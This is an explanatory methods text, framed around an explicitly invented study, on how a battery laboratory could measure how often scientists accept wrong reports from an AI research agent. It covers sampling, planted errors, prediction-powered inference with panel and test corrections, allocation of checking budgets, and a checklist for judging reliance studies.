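The study in this section and its results are invented. A battery laboratory uses an AI research agent to answer questions such as "Does this additive make the battery last longer?" The agent searches the literature, analyses old measurements and writes a report that ends in a yes or a no. Testing an answer takes six months of charging and discharging cells, so scientists must decide whether to build on a report before anyone knows if it is right.

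The laboratory wants to know how often its scientists accept wrong answers, and whether showing them the log of the agent's steps helps. Forty scientists can judge 50 reports each. Three outside specialists can serve as a panel, and the laboratory has money to test 100 answers. The agent has written 5,000 reports, of which about 4% are wrong.

### Why 2,000 decisions can hold almost no evidence

At a 4% error rate, a random sample of 50 reports will contain only about two wrong ones, and there is a 13% chance that it will contain none. Having all 40 scientists judge each report would produce 2,000 decisions, but it would not increase the number of wrong reports in the sample.

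Suppose two of the reports are wrong. One has a blatant flaw and 5 of the 40 scientists accept it, while the other has a subtle flaw and 35 accept it. Over-reliance is then 50%. It would have been about 12% if both flaws were blatant, and about 88% if both were subtle. The result mostly depends on which two wrong reports the laboratory drew, and recruiting 400 scientists instead of 40 would hardly help.

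This problem also arises in other fields. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to playing recorded calls to primates, warns that testing 40 animals with two recordings supports conclusions about those two recordings only. *Power contours* (2019) points out that when all participants see the same items, the number of items and the variation between them limit a study's statistical power, even with infinitely many participants. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) simulated online language experiments and found that 45 participants and 90 items gave more than 80% power to detect one effect, while 96 participants and 20 items gave less than 60%.

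The laboratory can do better by spreading the same 2,000 decisions over 500 reports, with four readers each. It can also have the agent answer every question ten times and label as "doubtful" the tenth of the reports whose answers are least consistent. Suppose those 500 doubtful reports contain 150 of the 200 wrong ones. The table compares the options, assuming that people accept half of all wrong answers, that this rate typically varies by 25 percentage points between wrong reports, and that the laboratory eventually learns which reports were wrong.

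| Reports judged | Wrong reports | Margin of error for over-reliance | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random, 40 readers each | 2 | ±36 points | All reports |
| 500 random, 4 readers each | 20 | ±14 points | All reports |
| 250 doubtful and 250 others, 4 readers each | 78 | ±11 points | All reports |
| 400 doubtful, 4 readers each | 120 | ±6 points | Doubtful reports |
| 50 with planted errors, 4 readers each | 50 | ±9 points | Planted errors |

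The third row has almost four times as many wrong reports as the second, but the margin shrinks only a little. To describe all 5,000 reports, the laboratory has to count each doubtful report as two and each of the others as 18. About three of the 78 wrong reports come from outside the doubtful group, and their larger weight means the 78 give only as much information as about 33 equally weighted ones.

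### The design and the plan

The laboratory chooses the last two rows and accepts that its main result will apply only to doubtful reports. Each scientist judges 40 doubtful reports, five reports with planted errors, and the unaltered versions of five other altered reports. To plant an error, the laboratory copies a report whose answer it has already confirmed but not published, then makes one change that reverses the answer, such as swapping the labels of the treated and untreated cells.

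About a third of what the scientists read is therefore wrong, compared with 4% in their normal work, which will probably make them more alert. Real studies make the same compromise. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), for example, the AI was wrong on 12 of the 40 X-rays. To keep the scientists from learning the error rate, the laboratory withholds all results until the end, as Anthis and colleagues did with the diagrams their participants made.

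For each report, scientists first read the question and the raw measurements and give their own answer. They then read the report, half of them with the log, give a final answer, and mark anything they think is wrong. The software records how long they take and which sources they open. The scientists earn a bonus for their decisions on the altered reports and the twins, whose answers are already known. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) similarly uses "sentinel" tasks, on which the AI is deliberately made to give a wrong label.

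Before anyone reads a report, the laboratory registers a plan that commits it to the following:

- The main measure is the share of decisions on doubtful reports in which a scientist accepted a wrong answer.
- A random number generator picks the 100 doubtful reports to test, and the laboratory tests all of them, however unpromising they look.
- The panel judges all 400 doubtful reports without seeing the scientists' decisions or the test results.
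- The analysis treats both scientists and reports as samples from larger groups. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that only a model which does this for the items supports conclusions about other items.
- Where the panel and the tests disagree, the tests count.
- Nobody calculates over-reliance until all 100 tests are finished.

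The last rule matters because results will arrive gradually. If a team recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stops when the result is favorable, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that allow repeated looks, but waiting for all the results is simpler.

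### Correcting the panel with test results

According to the panel, scientists accepted a wrong answer in 12% of the 1,600 decisions on doubtful reports. The panel makes mistakes, though, and the laboratory uses the 100 tested reports to estimate how much they affect this figure. On those reports, over-reliance was 11% by the panel's verdicts but 17% by the test results. The panel's figure was six points too low, so the laboratory adds six points to the overall 12% and gets 18%.

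This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It takes a cheap score for many items and corrects it with the true score for a few:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tested}} (y_i - f_i)$$

Here *N* is 400 and *n* is 100. If the panel calls a report's answer wrong, the cheap score *f* is the share of the report's four readers who accepted it. If the panel calls the answer right, *f* is 0. The true score *y* is defined the same way, using the test result instead of the panel's verdict. The cheap scores usually come from an AI model, but the formula doesn't require that. Survey statisticians have used the formula since the 1970s under the name "difference estimator", as Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*.

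The correction works however inaccurate the panel is, as long as the tested reports are representative. If the laboratory had tested the simplest reports first, and the panel had been right about nearly all of them, the correction would have been close to zero and the estimate would have stayed near 12%. Testing more of the simple reports would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, stress that researchers usually can't detect this problem from the data. When the chance of learning an outcome depended on the outcome itself, every method they tried was biased, including one that used only the known outcomes.

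A small tested subset also leaves a lot of uncertainty. For a random subset of a fixed set of reports, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{s^2}{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences *y* − *f*. Suppose it is 0.30. The margin is then about 5 points, so over-reliance is somewhere between 13% and 23%. With 25 tests it would have been between 7% and 29%. These intervals cover only the luck of which reports the laboratory tested. Conclusions about other scientists are less certain still.

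The panel's work on 400 reports turns out to have bought very little. Using the 100 tests alone would have given 17% with a margin of 5.4 points, compared with 5.1 after the correction. A cheap score can even make things worse if it is inaccurate enough, and *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the score an adjustable weight, λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y}_{\text{tested}} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{tested}})$$

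Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula again (17% + 12% − 11%), and setting λ = 0 leaves out the panel. If the correlation between *f* and *y* is 0.48, the best weight here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 17.6% with a margin of 4.7 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning studies, which is that the number of true scores needed falls by roughly the square of that correlation, or 23% here. The panel therefore improved precision about as much as 30 extra tests would have. A laboratory that knew this beforehand might have spent the panel's fees on testing instead.

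The comparison between scientists with and without the log needs a separate correction for each group. Suppose the panel's verdicts put over-reliance at 10% with the log and 14% without it, and the tests show that these figures are too low by 8 points and 4 points respectively. The corrected rate is then 18% in both groups, so the log made no difference. Adding the average correction of 6 points to each would give 16% and 20%, and the log would seem to help. Mozer shows that further tests don't reduce this bias, because a shared correction cancels out when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. The panel could easily be further off for one group, because a log that makes a subtle mistake look well reasoned would lead more people to accept the same wrong reports that the panel missed.

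### Where to spend the checking budget

The first 100 tests also show where further tests would be most useful. Suppose half of the reports are about whether an additive works and half about why it works. The differences between *y* and *f* have a standard deviation of 0.13 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, where the panel is wrong more often.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to split a checking budget between tasks like these. If everything were known, the best number of checks for task *q* would follow a rule that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934:

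$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

Here *w* is the task's importance, *A* is the variance that remains after making the best use of the cheap score, and *c* is the cost of a test. Suppose we use the variance of *y* − *f* for *A*, and the two groups are equally important and cost the same to test. The laboratory should then run about 75 of its next 100 tests on the "why" reports and 25 on the others. For a new set of 400 reports like the first, the margin would be 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for an even split. If testing a "why" report cost four times as much as testing one of the others, the best split would be about 61 to 39.

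A laboratory with no earlier results doesn't know *A*. Ye and colleagues' method estimates it during the study and chooses each new check using the results of earlier ones. In simulations, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an even split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer, and below about 24 labels per question the even split was more accurate. A laboratory with 100 tests and ten kinds of report has only ten tests per kind, so it should split them evenly.

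The laboratory can also choose individual reports, testing those where the panel's score is most likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, do this and correct for the unequal chances of selection in the same way as for samples of rejected work. They report saving more than 80% of the labels in some cases. However, a report that wrongly looks safe can distort the estimate. If a report had a 2% chance of selection and was picked, and all four readers had accepted a wrong answer that the panel had passed, that report alone would raise the estimate by 12.5 points. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that poor doubt scores can make this method less accurate than choosing at random, and recommend mixing the two. If half of the selection chance came from an even draw, the same report would raise the estimate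 by only 1.9 points.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler option in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They sorted items into ten groups by automatic score, checked the same share of each group and averaged the results. In their main tests, adding the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. The small gain makes sense because both methods use the same information. The laboratory's correction raised its estimate from 17% to 18% only because the tested reports happened to score 11% on the panel's verdicts instead of 12%. Checking the same share of each score group would have largely prevented that mismatch.

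Liu and colleagues also found that when early labels guided the choice of later ones, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88% to 94% of the time. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a severe shortfall of this kind on a dataset of rare events, and a good AI's errors are also rare. For a first study, I would trust the even draw within groups over any adaptive method.

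### When planted errors and later outcomes disagree

The scientists rejected 75% of the answers with planted errors. Of the 100 tested reports, 28 had wrong answers, and scientists rejected those only 39% of the time. The first result suggests that people are fairly good at catching the agent's mistakes, but the second suggests that they usually miss them. The gap is 36 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance doesn't explain it.

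| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 50 | 28 |
| Decisions | 200 | 112 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 150 (75%) | 44 (39%) |
| First answer was right | 160 (80%) | 60 (54%) |
| Right first answers kept (RSR) | 144 of 160 (90%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 6 of 40 | 2 of 52 |

The scientists' first answers account for about half of the gap. On the questions that the agent got wrong by itself, the scientists were often wrong too before they read the report. If 80% of their first answers had been right, as on the planted errors, and they had kept right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates as they actually did, they would have rejected about 57% of the agent's wrong answers. The other half of the gap arises because they also gave up right answers more often when the error was natural. Several explanations are possible, and testing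 each would take different data.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| The planted errors are of an easier kind | Plant new errors modelled on the 28 natural ones and see whether detection falls |
| The altered reports look artificial | Ask new readers to guess which reports somebody altered |
| Nothing in the report reveals the natural error | Give specialists a full day with each report and see whether they find a flaw |
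| Some of the failed tests are mistaken | Repeat all 28 failed tests and a sample of the successful ones |

The last explanation could matter even if the tests are good. If they wrongly fail 5% of right answers, about four of the 28 answers marked wrong are right. If every reader accepted those four, the real detection rate is 46% instead of 39%.

Suppose the repeated tests all give the same results, and the laboratory then hires the specialists. It mixes the 28 reports whose answers failed the test with 28 whose answers passed, and doesn't tell the specialists which are which. They find the flaw in 16 of the 28 failed reports. Scientists had rejected those 16 in 35 of 64 decisions, or 55%. They had rejected the other 12 in 9 of 48, or 19%, which is about as often as they rejected right answers (20%). Those 12 reports apparently gave the scientists no sign that the answer was wrong, so only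 a test of the battery would help, and telling them to read more carefully would not.

The two proxies are now much closer. People catch 75% of planted errors and 55% of the natural errors that a careful reader could find, though the second figure is based on 16 reports and has a margin of about 16 points. The laboratory should still report the 39% first, because its scientists will meet both kinds of natural error at work and can't tell them apart.

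### What goes into the report

The laboratory publishes its main results with the number of reports behind each one.

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that accepted a wrong answer, corrected | 18% | 13% to 23% | 400 reports, 100 of them tested |
| Wrong answers accepted | 61% | 49% to 72% | 28 wrong reports |
| Planted errors accepted | 25% | 16% to 34% | 50 altered reports |
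| Scientists' score minus the deference baseline | −3.5 points | −10 to +3 points | 100 tested reports |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The last row compares the scientists' 274 correct final answers, out of 400 decisions, with the 288 they would have got by accepting every answer the agent gave. They corrected 44 of the agent's wrong answers and replaced 58 of its right answers with wrong ones. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the study can't show whether their judgement helped or hurt, even on the reports where the agent is least reliable.

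The laboratory also publishes the uncorrected 12%, the registered plan with any departures from it, and the decisions with the names removed. It states that the results apply to doubtful reports and to readers who saw far more errors than usual.

### A checklist for judging someone else's study

Most weaknesses in a study of reliance leave a trace that a reader can find without the raw data.

| What to ask | Visible sign of failure |
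|---|---|
| How many different wrong outputs did people judge? | The paper counts participants and decisions but never wrong items |
| Did people do better than always agreeing with the AI? | The paper compares people who had the AI only with people who didn't |
| What is the over-reliance rate a percentage of? | The paper gives a rate without saying whether it covers all decisions, all wrong outputs or only cases where the person was first right |
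| Did the AI change people's minds? | The paper says the AI misled people, but has neither first answers nor a group without AI |
| Is the answer key more accurate than the AI? | The AI's error rate is close to the rate at which the experts disagree |
| Did the experts judge independently? | They saw the AI's answer first, or the paper doesn't say what they saw |
| Who chose the cases with known outcomes? | The paper scores "cases where outcomes were available" and doesn't count the rest |
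| Do the planted errors resemble real ones? | The paper presents the hit rate for planted errors as the rate for the AI's own mistakes |
| Would people reject sound work just as readily? | There is a hit rate but no false-alarm rate |
| Was the AI wrong unusually often? | Half the outputs were wrong, and the conclusions are about an AI that is rarely wrong |
| Did the researchers fix the analysis in advance? | There is no registered plan, or the main result depends on an exclusion made after seeing the data |
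| Do the participants and the AI match the conclusion? | The paper draws conclusions about experts from crowd workers or a simulated AI, a common weakness in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed |
| Do different proxies agree? | The abstract gives the flattering result, and the other one is in an appendix |
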